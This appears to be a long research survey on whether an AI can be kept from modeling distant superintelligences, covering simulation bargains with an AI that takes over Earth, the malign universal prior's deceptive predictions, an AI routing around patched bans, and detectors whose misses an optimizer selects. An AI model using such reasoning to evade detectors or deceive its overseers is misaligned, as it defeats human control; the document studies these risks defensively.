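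They also agree that, if there is a simulator, the AI is almost certainly a copy. They disagree about whether the AI's own existence is evidence for a world with many observers. Under the self-indication assumption, it is. Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, the AI's existence doesn't change the probabilities of the worlds, and the AI treats itself as a random member of the observers within each one (here, the original and its copies).

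Each rule has an example in its favor. Suppose a laboratory flips a fair coin and starts one instance of a program if it lands heads, or a million if it lands tails. If every instance bets on tails at even odds, nearly all the bets win over many repetitions, which favors counting. Bostrom's counterexample involves two cosmological theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. The counting rule would let a philosopher conclude that physicists needn't run the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the odds already favor the one with more observers by a trillion to one.

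With the counting rule, an attacking simulator can overcome any improbability by adding copies. If the AI thinks there is a one in a billion chance that a simulator exists, a trillion copies raise its credence that it is a copy to 0.999. Without the rule, that credence can never exceed the probability that a simulator exists. This limit protects the AI only while that probability is low. An AI that had somehow become 95% sure that a simulator exists would build the altered enzyme with or without the rule.

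Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, called uniform counting over observers "a critical learning failure". In a mild case, he said, the AI makes a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct them. In a severe case, the AI is 99.999% convinced that it is in a simulation and might make tens of thousands of mistakes, but he expected a competent learner to notice after the hundredth wrong prediction that it is not in one. Yudkowsky answered that the belief might not be an error. If a distant mind is running a million copies, a process that removes only false beliefs won't remove this one.

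Christiano's answer works where operators can see mistakes and the mistakes do little harm. He conceded that requiring even a few errors to do no damage is very demanding, since every prediction system can make the same error at once and keep making it until a person steps in. If an enzyme had a hidden function, the operators might see nothing to correct until it was in use.

### Using simulations against a hostile AI

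Rolf Nelson proposed the earliest version of the idea in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about future technology, as a way for humanity to deter a rogue AI. If people elsewhere or later succeed in building a friendly AI, it can simulate rogue AIs and treat them according to how they behave. A real rogue AI can't rule out that it is one of these simulations, so it has a reason to hold back. An early objection was that the rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looks at the outside world, in effect adopting its own epistemic exclusion. Participants in *Rolf Nelson: How to deter a rogue AI by using your first-mover advantage* recast the plan as cooperation, in which many rogue and friendly AIs simulate one another and none can move first.

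Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". Yudkowsky credited Christiano with seeing it as a security problem, in which the simulator is hostile and the AI is one we built. Christiano asked Yudkowsky not to name the problem after him. He thought it had been clear to several people before he wrote about it, and he sympathized with AI researchers who found such ideas a distraction from more ordinary problems.

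In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi developed Nelson's idea into a detailed offer. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and settles much of the universe. Humanity then runs many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI, convincing enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over. If the AI in a simulation takes control but binds itself to leaving the people on Earth free and unharmed, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether its world is real before doing so, it gets at most a server to run on.

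An AI that wants paperclips would give up one planet if its world is real and gain ten if it is in such a simulation. It should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of a reward is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Matolcsi lists several reasons the AI might lose more than one planet by complying. For instance, sparing Earth might slow its expansion, and he cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Allowing for rival civilizations that might be expanding toward us, he estimates the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. He thinks enough people would be willing to give up that much.

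Nate Soares had already dismissed weaker forms of the plan. He argued that people cannot fool a superintelligence with the simulations they could run today, and that they cannot get half the universe by promising less than half in return. He also argued that a well-designed agent ignores anyone who threatens to make its copies miserable. Matolcsi accepts these points and designs the offer to meet them. In his version, our distant descendants run the simulations and ask the AI for only a single planet. An AI that refuses still gets a tolerable retirement, partly so that the offer does not amount to a threat.

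Soares also saw no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than something else. He suspected that the outcome of our struggle with AI is largely fixed already. If 75 even-odds quantum coincidences separate us from success, then we succeed in about one in 4 × 10²² branches, and the survivors there could hardly obtain a single star for the humans in the failed branches, even by trading everything they owned. They would also have to guess the goals of each of many failed AIs, and might prefer to keep their planets for themselves.

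Matolcsi replies that the winners need not descend from our present moment. They could come from a civilization roughly like ours, even one that diverged from it two hundred years ago. Winners who know their success was unlikely can run more simulations to make up for it. They can also observe the values of the AI in each simulation, so they don't have to guess them. Matolcsi says he would give up resources to do this himself. Commenters pointed out that nothing he writes now can bind whoever he becomes after a million years of safety.

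A more difficult objection from the comments is that the AI can run simulations too. After winning, it could simulate its own early life many times and let every copy do as it likes, purely to reassure its younger self. Suppose humanity wins in one world in a hundred and then runs a million simulations. If the AI also runs a million in each world where it wins, a young AI that counts copies will be about 99% sure that it is not in one of humanity's simulations. The side that was more likely to win has the advantage because it can run simulations in more worlds. Matolcsi expects that the first AI to take over may reason less elaborately, which is possible but a weak reason for hope.

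Much of this debate also applies to environment coercion, with the roles reversed. Soares's objection is that a hostile AI can't know whom to please because there are too many possible simulators. If so, the enzyme designer can't know either, which protects it too. But a paperclip maximizer already has a settled goal, so simulators have to offer it something in return for cooperating. An AI that is still working out what its programmers meant may need no such offer, so coercing it should take fewer resources than bargaining with a hostile AI.

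An AI with an exclusion would not consider the offer. This is a small loss while people control the AI, because the offer matters only once they have lost control. But advocates of simulation bargaining want AIs to think about simulators, and have written for AIs to encourage this. Matolcsi says his main reason for publishing was to give a future AI evidence that people would keep the bargain. *Message to Any Future AI* is also written for an AI to find, and argues that its reader is probably inside a simulation that tests its benevolence toward humans.

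### Simulators inside the prior

So far the AI has reasoned its way to the simulators. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that an AI with a certain kind of prior would have them in its predictions from the start. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before it sees any evidence. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It gives a string of observations x the weight

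M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the weight of x followed by 1 with the weight of x followed by 0.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose two programs both reproduce everything a camera has recorded, but one is 1,000 bits long and the other is 990. The shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so if they disagree about the next frame, the reasoner favors the shorter one's prediction by 1,024 to 1. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that takes a trillion years to run has the same weight as one with the same number of bits that finishes in a second.

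Christiano's argument relies on the fact that the universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A very short program can specify simple physical laws and run a universe until intelligent life evolves in it. The inhabitants study their physics, discover how simple it is, and realize that what happens in their universe contributes to the universal prior. Some of them may want to influence other universes. They work out where someone is using the prior to make important decisions, and arrange for some easily specified part of their own world to reproduce the data that person is seeing. Because they predict that data well, their program keeps its weight. They can then choose when to make a false prediction that turns a decision in their favor.

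*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the version of the argument that most later writers discuss. It lists four kinds of program that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and the room, the second simulates the whole Earth, and the third simulates our universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. This last program could be the shortest of the four, much as the shortest way to write a program in an awkward language may be to call a better language from within it.

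To show how briefly an inhabited universe can be specified, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can produce very complex patterns. He allows about six bytes for the rule, eight for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and two for an instruction about which cell to read and when. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The eight bytes are a guess, since nobody has found a starting pattern that leads to intelligence. The simulators' program also has to be shorter than others that predict equally well, including the one that specifies our physics and then picks out the camera, so a low total isn't enough to settle the matter.

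The simulators also gain an advantage by choosing their targets. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior in which the simulators' universe is especially short to describe, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand matters to them. By ignoring everything else, they gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits.

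Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly for years and then lies need not be longer than one that is always honest, because it contains no instruction to lie. The program specifies only the physics that produced its inhabitants, who decide to lie for their own reasons. Xu also argues that rival simulators need not cancel each other out, since a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, and a hundred equal rivals could each agree to act with a probability of 1%.

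### How many bits the simulators need

Michael Cohen (2021), in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, denied that such programs make up most of the prior. He argued mainly that the inhabitants cannot see which part of their world the program reads out as its prediction, because the output leaves no trace inside that world. He saw no way for them to control the output on purpose, and thought that even if they could, a false prediction would risk ending their simulation.

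In the discussion that followed, Cohen estimated how many bits each stage of Christiano's story requires. He compared this with a program that searches directly for data that matter to decision-makers and reproduces them, and that has no inhabitants who could later become deceptive.

| What has to happen | Cohen's best guess, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Beings with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
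| The program has not yet started its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The beings guess well which output they control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to reproduce data that matter elsewhere | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| The direct program, with no inhabitants | 30 | 18–100 |

The stages of the simulators' route add up to 96 bits, against 30 for the direct program. This 66-bit gap gives the direct program about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight. Cohen later lowered his guess for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits.

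In 2016 Christiano had put the simulators' share of the prior at more than one in a million or one in a billion, without breaking it down as Cohen did. That corresponds to at most 20 or 30 bits for the entire route. He pointed out that Cohen's 15 and 5 bits together imply that only one civilization in a million would try, which he found "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". He also suggested that a program could scan many worlds for a conspicuous pattern that an advanced civilization is able to produce, which he thought would be simpler to write than a scan for important decisions. Cohen agreed that it would be a good deal simpler, but tentatively put the difference between the two scans at no more than 8 to 15 bits.

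These estimates are guesses about programs that nobody has written. Cohen's ranges go as low as 47 bits for the simulators' route and as high as 100 for the direct program, so by his own figures either could be shorter. Every ten bits changes a program's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so we can't tell from the exchange which kind of program dominates.

Christiano added that nobody runs any of these programs. An AI that relied on the universal prior would have to reason abstractly about what the prior contains, so the civilization would be, in his words, "imagined or reasoned about". Its members would have a reason to act only if they saw their choices as linked to somebody's thoughts about them. If none of them reason that way, he conceded, the argument fails. Environment coercion depends on the same assumption, because it requires distant minds to use logical decision theory.

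### Whether anyone could use such a prior

No computer can calculate the universal prior, because that would require knowing which programs run forever without producing an answer. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) considers this a serious and neglected problem for Christiano's argument. Simulators inside a computable universe can neither use the universal prior nor simulate anyone who does. At most, they can study people who use a practical substitute. Such a substitute has to favor fast programs, since nobody can wait for one that simulates an entire universe. The simulators' own program is extremely slow, so the substitute gives it almost no weight. The simulators can still influence the universal prior, but they can't reason about it well enough to benefit from doing so.

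A commenter replied that control takes less computing than full simulation, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how to win over the officials without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that treating the simulators as nearly perfect calculators may be the wrong kind of simplification. When a system contains a model of itself, a small error in the model can change the outcome entirely, and no one has shown that this case is different.

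A practical substitute considers only programs below some limit on length and running time. In expectation, its total loss exceeds that of any efficient program within those limits by at most that program's length in bits. If the efficient program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor can assign the truth a probability of 1 in 1,024 at most about a hundred times, because each such mistake adds ten bits to its loss. But the guarantee doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur, and a deceitful hypothesis that waits for an important decision needs to cause only one.

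Cole Wyeth, once a firm skeptic, partly changed his mind after talking with several agent-foundations researchers at a conference. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), he explains that the universal prior doesn't assume the reasoner is a computer inside the world it is predicting, so it doesn't favor data from a robot's camera over data from the middle of a star. A program that predicts the data by modeling the real world therefore needs extra bits to specify a viewpoint, such as a robot's camera or a brain. A program that models a universe of simulators who care only about decision-makers can omit most of those bits, because that universe already contains simulations of exactly those viewpoints.

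Wyeth quotes the decision theorist Wei Dai, who compares two universes with the same physical laws, one containing the real planet and the other colonized by simulators. A program that describes the view from the real planet needs the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. A program for a simulated view is about the same length, since it needs the same laws, different starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. But the simulators can run a trillion simulations, each with its own program, so together the simulations outweigh the original by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits. This is the counting of copies again, but here it follows from the formula, and nobody has to adopt it as a rule.

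The comparison assumes that such civilizations are not too rare, and Wyeth lists many other conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it fairly early, since specifying a very late time can take many bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and must have enormous computing power to spare. They may also need to coordinate with rival simulators whom they cannot easily predict. The universe they target must be computable, preferably simple, and contain someone able to reason about the simulators in return.

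The simulators also lose influence over time, because each important decision that passes without interference is evidence that there will be none. Wyeth expects a predictor to learn this eventually, though possibly only after many years. Wei Dai thinks simulators could avoid this by starting fresh simulations from the undisturbed original after each intervention. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question matters for alignment at all.

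### What a ban on the thought would miss

Matolcsi thinks the universal prior was never essential to the argument. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) does without a sum over programs and instead imagines a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict honestly. Humanity asks it whether, ten years on, the President will approve of having gone to war with neighboring aliens or of having given in to their demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. Then the oracle recalls Bostrom's writings and wonders whether it is in a simulation. If it is, whoever runs the simulation decides what the President says, so the oracle has to take the simulators' wishes into account to forecast honestly.

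How well an epistemic exclusion works depends heavily on how the simulators enter an AI's predictions. The oracle reasons its way to them, so a design that kept it from pursuing that reasoning would prevent the error. An AI with something like the universal prior has no such reasoning to block. Suppose the enzyme designer estimates whether a protein will fold by averaging over a vast number of hypotheses, some of which contain simulators. It never considers aliens, and a record of its reasoning would show only a probability for the fold, but the hypotheses containing simulators would already have influenced that probability according to their weight.

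Banning an AI from deliberately thinking about these minds does not remove hypotheses that contain them. To exclude those hypotheses, designers would have to identify every program that contains such minds and leave it out of the model class. This problem may never arise in practice, since no real machine can use the universal prior, and any limit on running time rules out programs that simulate whole universes. But a trained system also has learned assumptions that its makers did not write down, and nobody can confirm that it has no such hypotheses just by observing that it never mentions aliens.

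An AI could also wrongly believe it is in a simulation without imagining any distant mind. For example, people testing an AI's hacking skills might tell it that the network it can access is simulated, when they have mistakenly connected the AI to the internet. If the AI trusts the instructions over signs that the systems are real, it may break into a stranger's computers. Keeping the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences would not prevent this, because the false belief would come from its own operators.

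## Drawing the boundary of a forbidden topic

Before designers can keep distant minds out of an AI's hypotheses, they have to decide which hypotheses are about distant minds. This is hard because most facts affect other facts. Yudkowsky asked how to build an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. Whatever is down there affects the electricity bill, the smell in the hall and your next trip to the hardware store, and the AI has to predict all of these. He expected an AI under a naive ban to build something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

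His other example comes from arithmetic. Suppose a very good mathematician must never learn whether 333 is prime. A number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to a multiple of nine, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so the mathematician has to ignore this rule whenever 333 appears in decimal form. Working out 3 × (100 + 10 + 1) also reveals the fact, because the answer is 333 and 3 is visibly one of its factors. So does listing the 68 primes below 340, because 333 is not among them. To hide this one fact, the ban has to interfere with division, multiplication and counting.

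### A forecast that contains the forbidden fact

A small calculation shows why an accurate AI ends up with a substitute for the model it is forbidden to have. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the basement has flooded, and let Y be whether it has. Outside the basement there are three possible signs of a flood: a musty hall, a high water bill and a plumber's van in the drive. Each sign matches Y 90% of the time, and the signs are connected only through Y. The AI knows that the hall is musty and the bill is high, and it has to predict whether the van is there.

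- Probability of a flood, given two signs: 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81/0.82 ≈ 0.988
- Probability of the van: 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

An AI barred from all information about Y, the flood, can't use the hall or the bill, because they are evidence about the van only through what they show about the flood. Its best forecast is then 0.5. Anyone who sees a better forecast f can calculate the AI's estimate of the flood as (f − 0.1)/0.8, so a forecast of 0.89 gives 0.988. If the AI still reaches 0.89 after engineers delete every variable labeled "flood", it has an estimate of Y under another name.

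The forecaster can still keep whether the two signs agree, because they agree 82% of the time whether or not there was a flood. It can't keep what they agree on, because that is evidence about the flood. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the general limit. Let A be the forbidden fact and X the data. If a processed version of the data contains no information about A, it can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. For the hall and the bill, the limit is 0.94 bits out of 1.68. A version that keeps more than this reveals at least the excess about A, so one that keeps 1.2 bits reveals at least 0.26 bits about the flood.

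The accuracy lost to a ban depends on how strong the links are. If each sign matched Y only 55% of the time, the best forecast after two signs would be 0.51, so the barred forecaster would lose almost no accuracy by answering 0.5.

Neural networks form such estimates without being explicitly trained to. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. A process with three hidden states generated the symbols. The network never saw those states, but the researchers could read the probability it assigned to each one from its internal activity. In a harder case, the network distinguished between states of belief that implied the same forecast for the next symbol. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*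 (2026) extends the finding to large language models, which form these estimates from the text they are given. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), networks trained on data from agents that react to one another formed a separate estimate of each agent's hidden state. Those agents were mathematical processes far simpler than people, but a designer who wants an AI without models of minds should expect such models to appear wherever minds help to explain the data.

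Forbidding a conclusion leads to similar trouble. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *JFK was not assassinated*, imagined an agent that gives zero probability to President Kennedy's assassination, so no evidence can change its mind. If it ran security in Dallas, it would send everyone home. Just after the shooting, it would think the films were fake and the body was a double's. But as the supposed conspiracy kept producing flawless evidence, the agent would learn to expect more of it, and might eventually attribute the death to a single unrepeatable miracle. By then its forecasts would be almost the same as everyone else's, and experience would have undone the ban, "not in theory but in practice". In the comments, Armstrong added that the agent's errors are worst after a moderate amount of investigation. A task AI that had read a little about aliens and could not investigate further might stay at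 that stage.

### Four ways to state the ban

Designers could write the exclusion for the enzyme designer as a rule about subjects, models, questions or uses.

| What the rule restricts | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | No thinking about distant superintelligences | The same subject under another description |
| The permitted models | Civilizations appear only as numbers, such as a count per galaxy | Many permitted models that together do the work of a forbidden one |
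| The question | Never ask what a distant mind would want | A permitted question with the same answer |
| The use of the answer | No belief about distant minds may affect a design or a goal | Harm that the thinking itself causes |

A rule about subjects is the easiest to write, and developers can test one on training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI from a language model's training text, and the resulting model misbehaved less often than one trained on the full text. Adding examples of well-behaved AI, about 1% of the text, helped far more. A crude boundary can therefore be useful, but this one restricted the model's training text rather than its reasoning, and a model can sometimes infer a withheld fact from the rest of its data.

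A behaviorist AI is defined by a rule about which models it may use. The name alludes to the psychologists who refused to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, the rule requires a class of human models that clearly have no experiences, and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human. That includes modeling anything that people partly affect, which in a laboratory is nearly everything, from a handwritten protocol to the delivery date of a reagent. The programmers might be a special case, with models good enough to capture some of their intentions but too poor to help the AI manipulate them. The rule also has to limit how many permitted models the AI joins together, because together they could approximate a forbidden one, as many short straight lines can trace a curve.

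Rules about which questions an AI may ask are weak because an innocent question can have a forbidden answer. A rule against asking about the number 333 doesn't stop the AI from asking "What is 3 × 111?" In the same way, the question "What would any system that maximizes something do with more resources?" doesn't mention distant superintelligences, but its answer covers them.

A rule about uses lets the AI keep its true beliefs but gives it no reason to act on some of them. Armstrong had proposed something similar for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle gets its reward only in worlds where a random event erases its message before anyone reads it. It knows that people will probably read the message, but it gains nothing if they do, so it has no reason to manipulate them. The commenter gjm objected that an AI that acts as if X were true will also act on whatever follows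 from X. If it then saw that people had read the message, it would behave as if they had some mysterious other way of reading it. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that operators can switch an oracle off before this happens. An AI that works on an enzyme for months is harder to protect this way. A rule about uses also doesn't prevent mindcrime.

### Listing what to forbid or what to allow

Any of these rules can be written as a blacklist, which names what is forbidden, or a whitelist, which names what is allowed. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues against blacklists with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. The programmers find it planning to give people heroin and add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it starts developing a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to build a machine to do so,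 then to pay people to do it, and finally to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After each patch, the AI moves to the closest option that the patch doesn't cover.

Patching fails when the AI is searching for anything that serves its goal and the field is too rich for anyone to list the alternatives. It works in tic-tac-toe, because a programmer who bans the center can check that none of the other eight squares plays the same role. In chemistry, the set of molecules covered by the single word "poisonous" has an extremely complicated shape. The set covered by "alien mind" probably does too. An AI that may not explain the silent sky with aliens might consider self-copying machines of unknown origin, and a ban on those would still leave other descriptions of the same idea.

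Christiano replied that a system that maximizes something minus a list of bad cases "looks totally doomed", and that he expected sensible people to build something else. Yudkowsky suspected that the designs Christiano preferred would also search for a maximum somewhere. When a topic is excluded, the relevant search is for accurate predictions. An AI that settles for an adequate forecast has less reason to look for a substitute for the forbidden model, so the dispute is partly about how hard the AI optimizes.

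If the designers forget a subject when writing a whitelist, it stays off limits, so the oversight usually makes the AI less useful rather than more dangerous. The drawback is the work of reviewing requests to open new subjects. If the AI makes one request a second and each takes a person one minute to judge, the laboratory needs 60 reviewers working around the clock. Broader entries reduce this work but allow more subjects. "Chemistry" could include the origin of life, and "mathematics" includes reasoning about any mind that a computer could run. Arbital also warns that the whitelist works only if the AI never evades it, even by accident.

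### A detector for forbidden models

Unless people approve every subject by hand, some part of the system has to recognize forbidden models. The best-specified example is the test for persons that Yudkowsky called for in 2008, which may reject harmless programs but must never approve a program that is a person. A detector for distant minds could likewise be allowed to block some harmless models, as long as it never let through a model of a distant mind.

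Arbital sets three requirements for such a detector. It has to screen every hypothesis the AI might consider, withstand attempts to find loopholes, and clear enough harmless computations for the AI to do its job. Any one of these is easy to meet alone. In an example from Arbital's *Nonperson predicate*, a test that clears only rocks will never let a person through, but it also rules out everything needed to build a working AI. Meeting all three is hard because the detector must clear some very complex programs, such as acceptable models of people. Butnaru, a forum commenter, pointed out that the detector must also not commit mindcrime itself, as it would if it tested whether a program is a person by running one that is.

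The loopholes are more serious than a detector's error rate suggests. Suppose the AI compares a million candidate models of some data, and a thousand of them contain forbidden minds. A detector that catches 99.9% of those misses one, a failure rate of one in a million overall. But the AI selects the most accurate model rather than a random one, so if detailed models of minds predict best, it will choose the one the detector missed.

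Arbital outlines two kinds of AI that might meet the requirements. The first can modify itself and has a component that detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and passes it to the approved models. This detector must screen every proposed change to the AI as well as every hypothesis. The second cannot improve itself and runs on algorithms that people know completely, so its model classes are limited from the start, and the main task is to stop it from creating other models elsewhere. A large neural network is a poor fit for both, because it learns its models in training and nobody has a list of them.

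### Whether invisible aliens are easy to leave out

If Arbital is right that little else depends on aliens nobody can see, then these aliens are like a flood whose signs match close to 50% of the time, and the AI loses almost nothing by ignoring them.

A theorem about capable agents gives this some support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can achieve goals made up of as many as n successive steps, succeeding at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They proved that by asking the agent to pursue various goals and watching its choices, anyone could work out the probability P that an action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

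√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a flawless agent and goals of 51 steps, the error on an even-odds event is at most 0.1, so the agent must model the event fairly accurately. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, the bound is 0.002, which is twenty times the probability, so the agent may know nothing useful about the event. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state of its world to any other. This is roughly true of your basement but not of a civilization the agent can never reach. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they see only in part. Neither version implies that a competent task AI must model aliens.

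So the claim holds up fairly well for observations. It does worse for ideas, as some borderline cases show.

The Fermi paradox is the question of why we see no sign of aliens. Suppose an AI that designs enzymes thinks it 40% likely that life rarely starts and 60% likely that civilizations hide, stay at home or destroy themselves. If the ban deletes the explanations that involve civilizations and the AI rescales the rest, the AI becomes certain that life rarely starts. That belief is about chemistry, so the AI might rely on it when judging how often a random protein does anything useful. A better rule would leave the 60% in place under a label such as "unmodeled".

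*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI in a library reading Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a criminal whose slow replies suggest that he is not on Earth. Designers could keep the AI out of the library, but the essay argues that this would be poor practice for aligning later systems. A rule against modeling alien minds could let the AI note that a character may be an alien without working out what he wants. However, the essay warns that the AI might compare the hackers' situation with its own and wonder who its programmers really are. Because that thought begins as a doubt about people, a ban on aliens would not catch it until the AI's reasoning reached them.

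Payor's Lemma, a six-line proof used in game theory to show that two parties will keep an agreement, mentions only a statement and a symbol for provability. A company might want its AI to use the lemma to check that two trading programs will honor a contract. An AI that knows the proof can apply it to a distant superintelligence by substituting a different statement. As with 333, the AI can still derive the forbidden application if only that application is banned, and banning the general rule would also block legitimate uses such as the contract check.

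**A rival laboratory's AI** may be as capable as a distant superintelligence, but it is nearby, and the operators may want the enzyme designer to help guard their work against it. A ban on reasoning about *distant* superintelligences permits that. But the rival can do everything Yudkowsky feared from a distant mind, and more easily. It can send its threats by email, and if it steals the enzyme designer's code, it can actually run a million copies of it.

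To forbid one kind of superintelligence and allow the other, designers would have to separate two concepts that share most of their content. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in image generators in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They measured how much of a concept's internal activity overlaps with that of related concepts, and found 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. Horses and castles had about the same number of related concepts, so that number doesn't explain the difference. None of the thirteen removal methods they tested both erased a concept thoroughly and spared related ones. STEREO almost eliminated its targets, but its score for preserving related concepts was only 32 out of 100 for castles and 2 for dogs. SEOT, a gentler method, scored 85 on average but still produced the forbidden object in about a quarter of the tests with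 indirect prompts. For example, a generator asked for a jockey at a racetrack may also draw the horse.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions about how the generator works, the damage to other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L, where κ is the overlap, ε is the highest chance that the forbidden object still appears, and L is how sharply the output responds to internal changes. So if there is any overlap, removing a concept completely must damage others. Nobody has measured the overlap between distant and nearby superintelligences, but it seems likely to be closer to that of horses than castles.

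**The AI's own successor.** If the operators ask the AI to improve its own code, it has to predict what the improved version would do, and that version would be at least as capable as the AI itself. A rule that excludes all superhuman minds would prevent the AI from checking its successor, but an exception for successors would let it model a very powerful mind in detail. The simplest answer is to forbid the AI from building successors, which a laboratory could more easily accept for a task AI than for a sovereign.

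### How much leakage each harm allows

Yudkowsky replied that an exclusion need only be good enough. The flooded basement example shows that there is a middle ground. An AI whose estimate of the flood may not go above 75% can still forecast the van at 0.7, which is better than 0.5 and reveals less than 0.89. Christiano doubted that the middle ground was worth looking for. He wrote that an AI that is under control until it thinks about people has a "super scary bug" that will probably cause trouble some other way. His objection is fair when the danger is to the operators, but it doesn't apply to mindcrime, which can happen inside an AI that is working as intended.

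The exclusion only protects against blackmail if it fails too rarely for threats to be worth making, which is a much stricter standard when threats take few resources to make. Limiting the detail of the AI's models of distant superintelligences helps little, because a crude model can be enough for blackmail to work.

An exclusion meant to prevent environment coercion can be imperfect in a different way. It could let the AI make a rough, low estimate of the chance that simulators exist, as long as it kept the AI from weighting that estimate by the number of copies. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI's beliefs about its surroundings should never be enough to cause a catastrophe without a check through some direct signal, such as the stop switch. He also hoped for alarms that go off when the AI starts to imagine distant minds working out how to hack it. A brief lapse might be tolerable if such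 an alarm stops the work in time.

Letting a hostile mind run inside the AI even once could be fatal, so the failure rate has to be close to zero. The rule can still allow fairly detailed models, because only a model that can really think is dangerous. Designers might limit how much computing any model, or group of linked models, may use. They could enforce that limit without identifying what a model represents, although nobody knows how small a dangerous mind can be.

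Mindcrime has no safe failure rate, because every lapse adds to the harm. If an AI tries a trillion models detailed enough to be people and its detector misses one in a million, it creates a million people. Limiting computing power helps less with mindcrime than with distant superintelligences, since simulating a person presumably takes far less computing. A limit low enough to prevent the AI from simulating any dangerous mind could still allow it to simulate a great many people.

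## Keeping knowledge out of a trained model

These limits are all meant for an AI that could otherwise model distant minds. Designers might instead try to build one that never learned enough to do so.

A language model starts as a network of random numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network predicts the next word or piece of a word (a token) in an enormous body of text. Along the way it learns chemistry, French and the plot of *The Matrix* without anyone choosing them, and this knowledge ends up spread across the same parameters. Developers who want the model to be ignorant of one subject can remove the relevant text before training, try to remove the knowledge afterwards, or confine that knowledge to a part of the network they can delete. Much of the research on these methods concerns weapons, and aims for a model that can't help a user make a pathogen because it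 doesn't know how.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model ignorant of the biology behind biological weapons, using less dangerous questions from the same field as a stand-in. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and searched the training text for them. About 92% of documents passed and went straight into the training set. The stricter of their two filters discarded the rest. The other used a classifier, a small model that sorts documents, to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage of training, and restored about half of them.

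The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. On the harder form of the test, where a model cannot compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models substantially resisted learning the withheld subject through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on it. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the withheld knowledge.

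However, the filtered models still did well on questions about the excluded subject when given a passage that contained the answer. An AI that designs enzymes has to read scientific papers, so it might learn about an excluded subject from one of them.

Filters vary greatly in how much knowledge they remove. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and their model's score on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin over guessing, with no significant loss in other subjects. When the researchers added a second classifier, which had done best at sorting artificial test documents, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on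 the unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

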